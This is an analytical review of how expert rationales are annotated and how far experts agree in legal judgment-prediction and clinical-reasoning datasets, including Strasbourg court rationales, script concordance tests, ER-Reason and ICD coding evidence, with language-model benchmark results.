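The French models were scarcely better than chance at detecting supporting facts, and their scores look good mainly because that label was common. Supporting facts made up 39 per cent of the French test items, so tossing a coin between "supports" and "opposes" would have scored about 0.44, compared with about 0.17 in German and 0.04 in Italian. The Italian models and most of the German ones did detect supporting facts better than chance, but no model was clearly better than chance at detecting opposing facts.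 Better predictions did not reliably bring better explanations. Adding machine-translated cases to the training data of the model that learned from all three languages improved its predictions in every language but lowered its score for supporting facts in German and French.

### Naming an argument

Law students can agree very closely when the task is to classify what a court wrote. Habernal, Faber and colleagues employed six of them for a year to annotate 373 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights for *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022). The students marked each argument in the court's legal reasoning and labelled who was making it and which of 16 types it belonged to, such as an appeal to precedent or a test of whether a measure was proportionate. The researchers measured agreement with unitized alpha, a form of Krippendorff's alpha that compares both the boundaries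 of marked passages and their labels. Agreement on argument types was 0.70 in the first batch. After the students and their supervisors discussed the causes of disagreement and revised the guidelines, it was between 0.82 and 0.98 in the next five batches.

But a student who labels a passage as an appeal to precedent has not said whether the precedent decided the case. More than half of the marked passages carry the label "application to the concrete case", which covers both decisive and minor points. Work on the structure of judgments has the same limit. In *MARRO* (2025), three annotators sorted the sentences of Indian and British Supreme Court judgments by their role, for example as a lower court's ruling. Their average agreement was about 0.92, on measures that do not correct for chance. The annotators could recognise a lower court's ruling without having any view on whether it influenced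 the judges.

Classification gets harder when the categories are less visible in the text. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) had four law students, led by a doctoral student, look for eight types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. The table gives unitized alpha for the two parts of the project.

| Type of argument | Part one | Part two |
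|---|---|---|
| Earlier case law | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| History of the law | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Principles and values | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Purpose of the law | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wording of the law | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Place of a rule in the legal system | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Readers can usually spot arguments from case law and scholarship by their citations, but to recognise an argument from practical consequences, they have to decide why the court mentioned, say, the cost of a rule. Agreement on arguments from wording fell by almost half between the two parts, so practice did not necessarily help.

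### Unclear instructions or several good answers?

Low agreement could mean that researchers asked a vague question, and that lawyers would converge if the guidelines were clearer. It could also mean that a legal decision often has several good explanations, and that competent lawyers will keep choosing different ones however carefully researchers word the instructions.

Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators judged whether particular steps of legal reasoning occurred in analyses of Strasbourg cases. They gave identical answers 97 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.14 because nearly all the answers fell into one category. In RaVE, by contrast, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.36 on the average figures, so the two experts did choose largely different words.

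The best evidence for the view that vague questions cause the disagreement comes from a dataset built around a much narrower question. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of postgraduate legal experts annotate 1,623 documents from Indian criminal cases. Each pair worked on one section of the penal code, such as murder, cheating or rioting, and used only cases in which the court had upheld that charge. They marked the facts that made the section apply. In one case, two men attacked a farmer with axes while a third hit him with part of a plough, and the annotators linked this passage to both murder and rioting. Mean ROUGE-L between the two experts' annotations was 0.79.

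A lawyer applying a penal code knows what to look for. Once the charge is fixed and the annotator knows that the court upheld it, only a limited number of facts could make it apply. In a human rights complaint, the lawyer has more to decide, including which part of a right is at stake and how much weight each fact should carry. A narrow question can therefore raise agreement by clearing up confusion, but also by making some of the legal choices in advance. If a researcher asked two lawyers to find the paragraph in the invented detention case where the local court failed to give fresh reasons, both would mark paragraph 12 without deciding whether this failure was why the detention was unlawful.

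Even with a narrow question, the annotators of *PROSLEX* often needed a senior lawyer to settle their disagreements. That lawyer reviewed a sample of 50 pairs of annotations without seeing their ROUGE-L scores, and judged that 90 per cent of the pairs scoring below 0.75 needed a senior ruling. About 37 per cent of all cases went to the lawyer, who either picked the more accurate version or combined the two. Adhikary and colleagues do not report how often each happened, so we can't tell whether the disagreements were mostly errors, resolved by picking one version, or mostly cases where both annotators had seen something worth combining.

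Koref and colleagues came closer to testing the readings against each other, because they kept the question the same and changed the instructions. Over more than 200 pilot decisions, they repeatedly revised the instructions, sharpened definitions, merged categories, and added examples and flowcharts. For the three types of argument with the lowest agreement, these changes brought only modest gains. Clear mistakes were rare, and in most disagreements there were good reasons for either label. They concluded that the problem was the concepts of legal theory, which are widely understood in the abstract but unstable when lawyers apply them to real cases. The team itself judged most of the disagreements reasonable, and classifying an argument is a different task from choosing a reason. Still, if lawyers can't always agree on what kind of argument they are reading, better instructions alone are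 unlikely to make them agree on which facts justify a ruling.

Both readings are partly right, but for different kinds of disagreement. Instructions can settle how much to mark, how to treat repetition and which complaint an annotator should look for. These matters explain much of the difference between holistic and minimal annotators in India, and some of the worst scores in RaVE. They don't explain why two specialists in the same field, after ten pilot cases, still had a kappa below 0.3 on the complaints the database listed. A direct test would be to tell the same experts which complaint was the main one and which part of each article the applicant had invoked, and then have them annotate new cases. If kappa stayed near 0.3, the likelier explanation would be that there are several good answers.

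Dataset makers usually settle disagreements by letting one person decide. In the Czech project an arbiter chose between the students' labels, and an independent expert did the same for Habernal and colleagues. Both teams also released every annotator's original labels, so users can see which choices were unanimous and which were made by an arbiter.

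## Do outside lawyers' reasons match the court's own?

Chalkidis and colleagues released two sets of rationales for 50 Strasbourg cases, one from the court's judgments and one from an outside lawyer. The two sets match only partly. The court refers to some facts the lawyer thought irrelevant and leaves out some the lawyer marked. The lawyer and the court were partly answering different questions. It is also hard to tell what a court's reasons are, even after reading its judgment.

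### Silver from the court, gold from a lawyer

In the legal part of a judgment, the Strasbourg court often cites the numbered facts with phrases such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4". Chalkidis and colleagues wrote search patterns to find these references, and the cited paragraphs form the silver rationale. Because the search is automatic, all 11,000 cases in the dataset have silver rationales.

For the gold rationales, a lawyer with experience of Strasbourg cases read only the facts of 50 cases and marked the paragraphs that suggested a complaint. The researchers chose cases of moderate length from a range of countries, and limited them to the rights to life, freedom from torture, liberty and a fair trial. Rulings on these rights depend more on the facts than rulings on, say, freedom of expression. The lawyer also picked the rights he thought each applicant should have invoked. His choices matched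 the applicants' actual complaints with an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the best model.

Both sets are named "allegation rationales" in the dataset, but the name fits only the lawyer's, because the court's references come from its ruling rather than the applicant's complaint. In the invented detention case, the silver rationale would be paragraphs 12 and 19. A lawyer following the gold instructions would probably also mark paragraph 23, because the weight loss suggests a separate complaint about prison conditions.

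The silver set also mixes facts that help the applicant with facts that help the state. The search works the same way whoever wins, and judges who find a violation may still cite a fact in the state's favour to explain why it was not enough.

On average, the silver rationales cover 31 per cent of the paragraphs in the 50 cases, and the lawyer's gold rationales cover 36 per cent. Chalkidis and colleagues found that the silver rationales usually leave out some paragraphs the lawyer chose and include others the lawyer did not. According to the lawyer, the extra paragraphs do not support any allegation and appear for technical reasons. One example is a statement that the national court did not accept the applicant's allegations. But such a fact may matter a good deal to the judges, who have to assess how the national authorities responded.

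The researchers describe these differences in words but give no overlap score. In a case with 25 paragraphs, the averages correspond to about eight silver paragraphs and nine gold ones. Two random selections of those sizes would share about three paragraphs, and the actual overlap could be anything up to eight.

*Knežević v. Croatia* shows how broad an allegation rationale can be. Croatian courts repeatedly extended a man's pre-trial detention on drug charges, keeping him in custody until November 2013. The lawyer marked 10 of the 15 paragraphs, since almost every extension suggests a complaint about liberty. A ruling could rest on far fewer, such as those about whether the law allowed detention beyond two years. The lawyer noted that part of a gold rationale can be enough to justify an allegation.

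### Do both sets favour the same models?

Chalkidis and colleagues tested five versions of one model that differed in what training rewarded. Each version selected about 30 per cent of the paragraphs.

| Version | R-precision, silver | R-precision, gold | F1, silver | F1, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection must beat a random one | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.409 | 0.483 |
| No extra requirement | 0.431 | 0.519 | 0.373 | 0.457 |
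| Trained on silver rationales | 0.431 | 0.514 | 0.391 | 0.468 |
| Selected and unselected text must differ | 0.430 | 0.509 | 0.385 | 0.458 |
| Selection must beat the unselected text | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.375 | 0.445 |
| Random paragraphs | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.278 | 0.302 |

On R-precision, the versions rank in the same order on both sets, apart from a tie on silver. The researchers concluded that silver rationales may be good enough for ranking systems in a competition, but the evidence for this is thin. On F1, the two lowest versions swap places. On the silver rationales for all 1,000 test cases, the version with no extra requirement drops to last of the four with reported scores. Scores also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation over 0.06 for some versions, which is more than the gap between the best and worst versions.

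Even a reliable ranking would not show that the court and the lawyer had the same reasons. A model will score better against both if it learns to skip paragraphs that neither is likely to rely on, such as the one that gives the applicant's date of birth.

### Does "gold" deserve its name?

A person made the gold set and a program made the silver one, so the names are correct in the usual sense. But silver is the closer guide to the court's reasons, because only it comes from the court's own text. The names are misleading here because they suggest that silver is a rough approximation of gold. Gold is better for a tool that helps applicants work out what to complain about, though no second lawyer's marks are available to show how far another expert would agree with it.

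The silver set is still only an indirect record of the court's reasoning. The search gives a passing reference the same weight as a decisive one, and it misses any fact that the judges discuss without citing its paragraph number. "Court-cited" and "lawyer-marked" would be more accurate names.

The names matter because other researchers reuse the data. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, used the gold rationales to test both models that predict violations and models that predict allegations. They did so on the stated hypothesis that paragraphs suggesting an allegation should also be relevant to whether a violation occurred. Their best violation model had an R-precision of 0.46 against the lawyer's marks, and their best allegation model had 0.45. With standard errors of about 0.03, these scores can't show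 whether the two tasks call for different paragraphs.

### Who writes the court's reasons?

Both sets consist of paragraphs from the facts section. T.Y.S.S and colleagues point out that the court's staff draft this section during the proceedings but finalise it only after the court has reached its decision. An outside lawyer who sees "only the facts" may therefore be reading a text shaped with the outcome in mind.

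The human rights expert on their team described how this could happen. In cases where the court holds that a state had a duty to protect someone, it can highlight what the authorities failed to do and find a violation, or highlight their efforts and find no violation. It may also highlight particular facts to make a case look like or unlike an earlier one. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, go further and call the facts in current datasets "post-hoc justification".

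There is firm evidence that facts sections contain clues to the outcome, although the clearest clues come from layout. In an older Strasbourg dataset, the court had rejected more than a third of the training cases on formal grounds, and the dataset labeled these "no violation". The facts sections in these cases begin at lower paragraph numbers. When T.Y.S.S and colleagues removed the numbers from the test cases, a model's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.51. The model had relied on the numbering, so the result doesn't show whether staff slanted their account of events. But it is a reason to doubt any description of a court's facts as neutral input. For example, *JuDGE* (2025), a benchmark for generating Chinese judgments, defines the fact description as a "clear and unbiased summary" of the circumstances.

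The legal part of a judgment can have several authors too. In Strasbourg, registry lawyers often draft it, and in many other courts law clerks do. The judges then have to agree on a text. Suppose one of the four majority judges in the invented case refuses to sign a draft that relies on paragraph 15, because he does not want to rule on access to case files. The other three remove the reference to keep his vote. The silver rationale would then omit a paragraph that three judges thought important, and no outside reader would know.

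Judges who accept the result for different reasons can write a concurring opinion, and those who reject it can write a dissent. These opinions help show where a panel disagreed, but they contain one judge's stated reasons, not the court's. A program that searched them along with the main judgment would mix that judge's reasons with the court's. Valvoda and Cotterell acknowledge a similar problem in their data, which records the reasoning in each case as a single argument even when the judges reasoned differently.

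### Do models rely on the precedents that judges cite?

Judges also justify rulings by citing earlier cases, but neither the silver nor the gold rationales include these citations. Valvoda and Cotterell argue that marked facts are inadequate as a legal explanation because lawyers and judges reason by relating the facts of a new case to earlier decisions. They therefore compared the precedents that Strasbourg judges cite with the cases that most influence a model.

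For a model that predicts outcomes, only a case in its training data can act as a precedent. The obvious way to measure a training case's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how much the model's error on a new case changes. With about 8,000 training cases, that would require 8,000 rounds of training. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate what would happen if a training case z had slightly more weight. The estimated effect on the error for a new case z′ is:

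influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the model's error on a case, ∇ℓ is how that error changes with each of the model's parameters, and H contains the second derivatives of the total training error. The influence is large when parameter adjustments that reduce the error on z also greatly change the error on z′.

Valvoda and Cotterell then sorted precedents in two ways. A precedent is applied if it has the same outcome as the new case, and distinguished if the outcome differs, in which case the judge has to explain why the earlier decision does not settle the matter. A precedent is also positive if the court found a violation and negative if it did not. They used a narrow definition of precedent, which covers only the cases the judge cites (cited precedents), and a broad one, which covers all the training cases in which applicants invoked the same rights (claimed precedents).

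The table shows the number of precedents of each type and their correlation with influence in the model that gave the highest correlation. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Type of precedent | Cited: number | Cited: correlation | Claimed: number | Claimed: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, positive | 2,012 | 0.013 | 643,377 | 0.180 |
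| Applied, negative | 296 | 0.003 | 129,239 | 0.027 |
| Distinguished, positive | 114 | −0.003 | 54,099 | −0.026 |
| Distinguished, negative | 79 | −0.002 | 30,203 | −0.023 |

The study's main figure of 0.18 is for claimed precedents, which no judge selected. For precedents that judges did cite, no model's correlation exceeded 0.013.

That number looks worse than it is, because citations are so rare. If a judge cites a fraction p of the training cases, the highest possible Spearman correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). If a judge cites five of 8,000 cases, and those are also the model's five most influential, the correlation is still only 0.04. The top row has about 320 times as many claimed precedents as cited ones, which raises the maximum by a factor of up to 18. The observed correlation rises by a factor of 14, from 0.013 to 0.180, so rarity alone could explain the difference. A fairer test would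 count how many of the judge's citations appear among a model's most influential cases. Valvoda and Cotterell did add a measure based on retrieving precedents, and report that it confirms the same trends.

The correlations for distinguished precedents are negative, which rarity cannot explain. An earlier case about the same rights but with the opposite outcome tends to pull a simple classifier towards the wrong answer, but a judge can cite that case and explain what makes it different. The researchers' alternative model, which treats "no violation" and "right not invoked" as separate outcomes, had slightly positive correlations, of at most 0.02, for claimed distinguished precedents.

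Models that predicted better did not match the judges more closely. The most accurate model had an F1 of 0.68 and an overall correlation of 0.085, while one with an F1 of 0.67 reached 0.157. All of them build on BERT or a legal version of it, so these results are weak evidence about current language models. The categories are also approximate because a program inferred them from case outcomes. A case that a judge cited only for a definition counts as applied if the two cases had the same outcome.

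### Which of a court's reasons bind later courts?

In common law systems such as England's, only part of a judgment can bind later courts. Lawyers call that part the ratio decidendi, the reason for the decision, and the rest obiter dicta, things said in passing. Judges rarely identify the ratio themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, readers construct it from the judgment, and even when a court does state its ratio, later courts are not bound by the exact wording.

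The encyclopedia's example is a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although it had no contract with the drinker. The ruling might cover drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. All three readings fit the facts, but they lead to very different legal rules.

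*What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two classic views of where the ratio lies. On the conventional view, which the paper attributes to Lord Halsbury, the judge's reasoning is what binds. Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that the ratio consists of the material facts, meaning those the judge treated as important, together with the decision on them. One of his grounds was that many judgments are binding even though they contain little or no reasoning.

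*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article on the same dispute, gives four reasons for doubting that the ratio is the rule a judge states. The judge may state no rule, a rule that is too wide, or one that is too narrow, and different judges in an appeal court may state unrelated rules. The last problem also affects anyone who wants a single reference rationale from a divided panel.

Valvoda and colleagues cite the legal scholar Neil Duxbury's observation that judges who dislike a precedent concentrate on its facts more than Halsbury's view would predict. This is further evidence for Goodhart's view, but the judges may be doing this as a tactic, because it is easier to say that the facts were different than to overrule a colleague's logic.

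The main difficulty for Goodhart's theory is that the same fact can be described more or less generally. In the invented case, the material fact could be five extensions in identical wording or any extension without fresh reasons. Readers usually choose between such descriptions by looking at the court's reasoning, which the theory was meant to make less important. Goodhart's defenders can answer that the reasoning is evidence of which facts the judge thought material but is not itself binding.

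Lücke, in the *Bond Law Review*, calls Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the ratio so far but finds its key words, "material" and "facts", ambiguous. He takes "material" to mean important for justifying the decision, and "facts" to mean the actual events, which later courts compare by analogy with those in new cases. On this reading, nobody has to fix one level of description in advance. Later judges must still decide which similarities matter, so the disagreement arises then instead.

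Both of the broader philosophies behind this dispute are present in English law. Leggatt (2024), in *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture by a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes them as two coexisting approaches. In the older one, which he finds in the work of the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, decisions are evidence of a shared body of law that has no authoritative wording. In the other, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, judges make rules much as a legislature does. He says lawyers mostly combine the two without noticing the inconsistencies.

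Given this debate, an outside lawyer's rationale may differ from the judgment without being wrong. A lawyer who works out what a case stands for is doing what later courts do, and may legitimately arrive at a reason the judge never stated.

Valvoda and colleagues tried to test Halsbury's view against Goodhart's with data from the Strasbourg court, which has no formal doctrine of binding precedent, though there is strong evidence that it follows its own case law. They trained models to predict a new case's outcome from its facts, then added the outcomes of the cases it cites, along with either the facts or the arguments of those cases. The remaining uncertainty was 2.99 nats (a unit of information) with the new case's facts alone, 2.81 with the precedents' facts added and 2.68 with their arguments added. The arguments reduced uncertainty by 10 per cent and the facts by 6 per cent, which the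 researchers took as support for Halsbury.

The pattern reversed for some rights, including the right to life and freedom of assembly. The researchers suggest that judges rely on comparing facts when a right is hard to turn into a clear test, but they had too few cases per right to be sure.

*ECtHR-PCR* (2024), a dataset for finding relevant Strasbourg precedents, provides evidence for the same conclusion. Searching only the legal part of earlier judgments worked better than searching the facts section or the whole document. The paper suggests this is because the legal part restates the important facts and leaves out the rest.

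If so, neither experiment is a fair test of Goodhart's view. His material facts are the ones a judge singles out in the legal part of the judgment, whereas the facts section includes all the others too. Valvoda and colleagues also gave their models only 512 tokens of text from the precedents. Because facts sections are chronological, much of that text was probably background.

### Training on the court's own words

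Some datasets avoid outside annotators by using the court's reasoning as the rationale. In Chinese judgments, the "court view" is the passage where the court explains its decision. *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases* (2018) introduced a dataset for generating these passages from the facts. A program takes the paragraph that begins "our court identified that" as the facts, and the text between "our court hold that" and the criminal charge as the rationale. Nearly all the documents fit this pattern, so no one had to annotate them.

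More recent projects use much the same method. The dataset behind *ShiZhi* (2025), a language model for writing court views, draws on judgments from 1985 to 2021 and excludes any document in which the search fails to find either part. In *ChJGBench* (2026), a model receives the court's findings of fact and the procedural background and must produce both the reasoning and the final ruling.

In these datasets, the court supplies both the decision and the reasons, so no outsider has to guess why it ruled as it did. The datasets also preserve whole arguments, including the legal steps that marked paragraphs leave out. But the text is the version the court chose to publish, whoever drafted it. The selection of cases can also matter, as in the 2018 dataset, which includes only cases with one defendant and one charge, where a court has less to weigh.

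The input has the same weakness as in Strasbourg, because the court wrote the facts as well as the reasons. By the time it writes "our court identified that", it has already decided which witnesses to believe and which events to mention. A model trained on these pairs can learn how courts argue from settled facts to a result, but the pairs don't show how a judge decides what happened when two accounts conflict.

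## Do clinicians' reasons match each other's and the treating clinician's?

Physicians who read the same case broadly agree on which diagnoses are likely, but they often disagree about how heavily to weigh a particular finding. It is harder to tell whether their reasons match the treating clinician's. Unlike a court, which publishes its reasons, the treating clinician leaves a note written for other purposes, so researchers who build medical datasets usually ask someone else to supply the reasoning.

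### A test scored against a panel

Medical schools had to deal with disagreement among experts long before AI developers did. One result is the script concordance test, which the medical educator Bernard Charlin described in 2000. According to one theory, clinicians use networks of knowledge called "scripts" to connect illnesses with their signs and treatments.

*Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives a typical question. A 45-year-old man comes to an emergency department after five hours of chest pain and shortness of breath. The examinee is considering a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and then learns that the man's right leg is swollen, with dilated veins. She rates how this finding changes the likelihood of an embolism from −2 to +2, where 0 means no change. ER-Reason uses the same scale.

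The test has no answer key in the usual sense. Instead, a panel of experienced physicians takes it under the same conditions, and their answers become the key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, set out the traditional formula:

credit for a rating = (panel members who chose it) / (panel members who chose the most popular rating)

Suppose ten physicians rate the swollen leg. Seven choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0. An examinee who answers +2 earns 7/7, or 1. An answer of +1 earns 2/7, or 0.29, and an answer of 0 earns 1/7, or 0.14. Negative ratings earn nothing because no physician chose them. The test score is the average credit over all questions, multiplied by 100.

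Even experts can't expect full marks under this formula. If the whole profession split 70/20/10 on the swollen leg, a physician picked at random would earn 0.77 on average. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), the 47 radiation oncologists tested had a mean score of 76.67 per cent, compared with 51.62 for medical students. A model's score therefore needs comparing with specialists' scores, which may be well below 100.

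Examiners normally treat a multiple-choice question that divides the experts as a bad question. For a script concordance test, they want some disagreement, because Fournier and colleagues report that such questions better distinguish experienced examinees from inexperienced ones. But they regard very wide disagreement as noise. Wan and colleagues rewrote or dropped any question on which their panel's answers split into two camps or scattered evenly across the scale. This makes sense for an exam, but it means the most divisive questions may be missing when the test is reused as data on how physicians think.

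This method captures what a panel of peers accepts, which is one of the five things "ground truth" can mean. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a 2026 study with a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect pooled expert opinion, not an external standard. The formula gives the same credit whether or not the man with the swollen leg has a clot.

### Does the same rating mean the same reason?

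Two physicians could both choose +2 for different reasons. To check, Wan and colleagues had 209 medical students explain their thinking before answering each question in a set of 38. One of the researchers then compared the students' explanations with the panel's. The reasoning matched for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit and 696 of the 700 that earned partial credit.

These rates are far higher than any in the legal datasets, and the study's set-up helps explain why. The panel members taught the students. The cases were deliberately simple, and there are few competing arguments to make about a clot when a patient has a swollen leg. The researcher also judged whether each explanation was broadly consistent with a consensus, which is a much looser standard than marking the same words.

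The partial-credit answers are more surprising. The students who gave them chose a rating that only a minority of the panel had chosen, yet nearly all gave reasons that matched the panel's. People can apparently share a reason and still disagree about its strength. A dataset that stores only ratings would record only the disagreement.

Students can also get no credit for sound reasoning if they assume different facts from the panel. In one question, a 45-year-old man has had upper abdominal pain for three days, and antacids relieve it. The panel's favourite answer was that this relief makes an endoscopy much less appropriate, since the procedure is invasive and he has no warning signs. Some students got no credit because they assumed that the pain had persisted or come back, which would make an endoscopy more appropriate. The team later added a sentence saying that he had never had similar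 pain before. The study counts only three answers of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that a "significant number" of students made the assumption, so the true rate may be higher than reported. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in law, where two human rights experts agreed least when they lacked context about a complaint.

### Language models and the panel

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, turned the test into a benchmark of 750 questions from ten collections. Nine were previously unreleased, so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. They compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for patients' care). GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6 per cent, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet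 (58.8), o1-preview (58.5) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4). The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attendings.

Luck explains little of this. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) simulated an examinee who guessed at random and scored about two standard deviations below the real examinees' average.

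The published version of the benchmark study covered ten models. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, reports that OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1 per cent. The models chose extreme ratings too often and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. The problem was worse in models trained to reason step by step, and the summary suggests that such training may make a model less flexible when a case is uncertain. But o3 is also a reasoning model, so the training can't always be a serious handicap.

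Some of the gap may also come from how models use the scale. If most of a panel chooses +1, a model that uses the same clue but answers +2 may get very little credit. The students' partial-credit answers followed this pattern, with shared reasons but different ratings. To separate poor reasoning from poor calibration, researchers would have to compare the models' explanations, as well as their ratings, with the panel's.

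All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) has since included the public questions in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks for language models.

### Two emergency physicians and a third

ER-Reason, a benchmark from Mehandru and colleagues, applies the same idea to real patients. Its 2026 revision contains 25,174 notes on 3,437 people who visited the emergency department of a large academic hospital between March 2022 and March 2024. Emergency physicians turned the notes on 194 cases into questions. Each case has a short summary, three to five possible diagnoses, and findings, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that appear one at a time.

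The dataset has 787 questions about how a finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. Two attendings scored each question independently, a third settled their disagreements, and the consensus became the reference. Each question also has a short written rationale from a physician.

The two attendings gave exactly the same score 52.6 per cent of the time. They agreed better on the final diagnosis, where the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the possible diagnoses averaged 0.766. The lists are short, so a small difference in order lowers the correlation a lot. Swapping two neighbouring diagnoses lowers it from 1 to 0.8 in a list of four, which is close to the attendings' average, and to 0.5 in a list of three.

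These figures are probably typical of such studies. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues in which two physicians scored lists of possible diagnoses for real emergency cases. The physicians gave the same score 54 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

Adjudication removes these disagreements from the reference. If the agreement rate of 52.6 per cent holds for all 787 questions, the two attendings gave different scores on about 370 of them. Suppose one attending scores a fast heart rate as +1 for an embolism, the other scores it as 0, and the third physician decides on +1. A model that answers 0 loses points even though a qualified emergency physician gave the same answer. It would have earned half credit under the traditional formula with all three physicians as the panel. The consensus would also be +1 if the second attending had answered −2,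 so users of the reference can't tell whether the attendings differed slightly or contradicted each other.

ER-Reason's weighted kappa softens the penalty for near misses, but the penalty depends only on the distance from the consensus, not on whether any physician chose the model's answer. The researchers used only three physicians because the work is specialised and slow. Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 panel members for important exams and warn of larger errors with fewer than ten.

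The table shows how closely rankings of the possible diagnoses agreed at the end of a case. For the physicians, it compares the two attendings with each other. For the models, it compares each model with the consensus, first without help and then with the physicians' written rationales for every step.

| Who ranked the diagnoses | Correlation, no help | Correlation, with physicians' rationales |
|---|---|---|
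| Two attendings, compared with each other | 0.766 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.627 | 0.841 |
| o4-mini | 0.610 | 0.789 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.602 | 0.803 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.601 | 0.796 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.573 | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.562 | 0.814 |
| Phi-4 | 0.443 | 0.742 |

Without help, every model is below the physicians, and the true gap is probably wider than it looks because it is easier to agree with a consensus than with one colleague, especially for someone whose own answers went into it. If the third physician always picked one of the two existing scores, the attendings would match the consensus on about 76 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 53 per cent for each other. Their rankings would probably also correlate with the consensus at more than 0.766.

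When given the rationales, all the models except Phi-4 exceed the physicians' figure. This result is weaker than it seems because the rationales come from the same annotation as the reference, and some contain the answer. One dismisses pulmonary embolism with the words "making it the least likely diagnosis". Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may help partly by pointing a model to the most relevant diagnosis.

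ER-Reason represents the treating clinicians mainly through their decisions. For each visit, the dataset records how urgent the case was, what the diagnosis was and where the patient went next. The best model without extra prompting matched the recorded diagnosis code exactly in 39.9 per cent of cases. Answers to the reasoning questions are instead compared with the annotating physicians' consensus, which the treating clinician does not confirm. If an emergency physician admitted a patient because he looked grey and frightened, the scores would not reflect that reason unless she had written it down.

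### Billing codes that outlived their reasons

After a patient leaves hospital, a coder, rather than the clinician, reads the record and decides which International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes to assign. The hospital uses these codes for billing and audits. Large research databases keep the codes, but not which lines of the record the coder relied on. Two datasets try to supply this missing evidence in different ways.

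MDACE (2023) covers hospital records in the MIMIC-III database. Professional coders recoded each chart from scratch, with the original codes available to consult, and marked the text that supported their own codes. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) introduced RD-IV-10, which uses the newer MIMIC-IV database. Its annotators received a discharge summary with the original codes and highlighted every passage that supported each code.

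| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Professional coders | Two people with medical degrees, one of whom did nearly all the work |
| Whose codes they explain | Their own | The original coder's |
| Documents | 354 | 150 |
| Marked passages per document | 14.10 | 35.94 |
| Average length of a passage, in tokens | 2.13 | 5.44 |
| Average overlap with the original codes | 37.00% | 93.15% |

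The two overlap figures measure different things. RD-IV-10's annotators saw the original codes, so the shortfall from 100 per cent is the share of codes for which they found no support. MDACE's coders made new decisions under ICD-10, and a program then translated their codes into the older ICD-9 to compare them with the originals. The 37 per cent overlap could reflect real disagreement between coders, differences between the two coding systems or translation errors, so it should not be read as the share of original codes that had supporting evidence.

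MDACE therefore records its annotators' reasons for their own decisions, while RD-IV-10 records possible justifications for decisions someone else made. The difference matters when testing a model on them. A coding model trained on the original MIMIC-III codes had a precision of 78 per cent on its eight most confident codes, but 55 per cent when Li and colleagues scored it against MDACE's codes for the same hospital stays.

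#### Codes without support

In RD-IV-10, 199 of the 2,422 original codes, or about 8 per cent, have no supporting passage. Li and colleagues attribute most of these gaps to mistakes by the original coders, but their list of unsupported codes suggests that some of the evidence may be in text missing from the public discharge summaries. The most frequent entry by far, in nearly 20 records, is a personal history of nicotine dependence. Clinicians normally mention smoking in the social history section of a discharge summary, which the public version of MIMIC-IV generally blanks out. The code for inserting a central venous line appears at least five times, and hospitals often document such procedures in a separate note.

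A hospital coder can usually consult the whole record, but the annotators had only the discharge summary. In many of these cases, the coder may have had a good reason in a part of the record that the annotators never saw.

#### One mention or all of them?

RD-IV-10 includes only a small check of agreement, in which the second annotator marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 documents. The average F1 was 0.53 on words and 0.32 on whole passages. The passage score is so strict that it counted "MRSA UTI" followed by a stray space as a mismatch.

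The annotators differed on words mostly because the second marked more than the first, although both were instructed to highlight all the supporting text. The second annotator chose about 80 per cent of the words the first chose, but the first chose only 44 per cent of the second's. The holistic and minimal annotators of Indian judgments differed in the same way.

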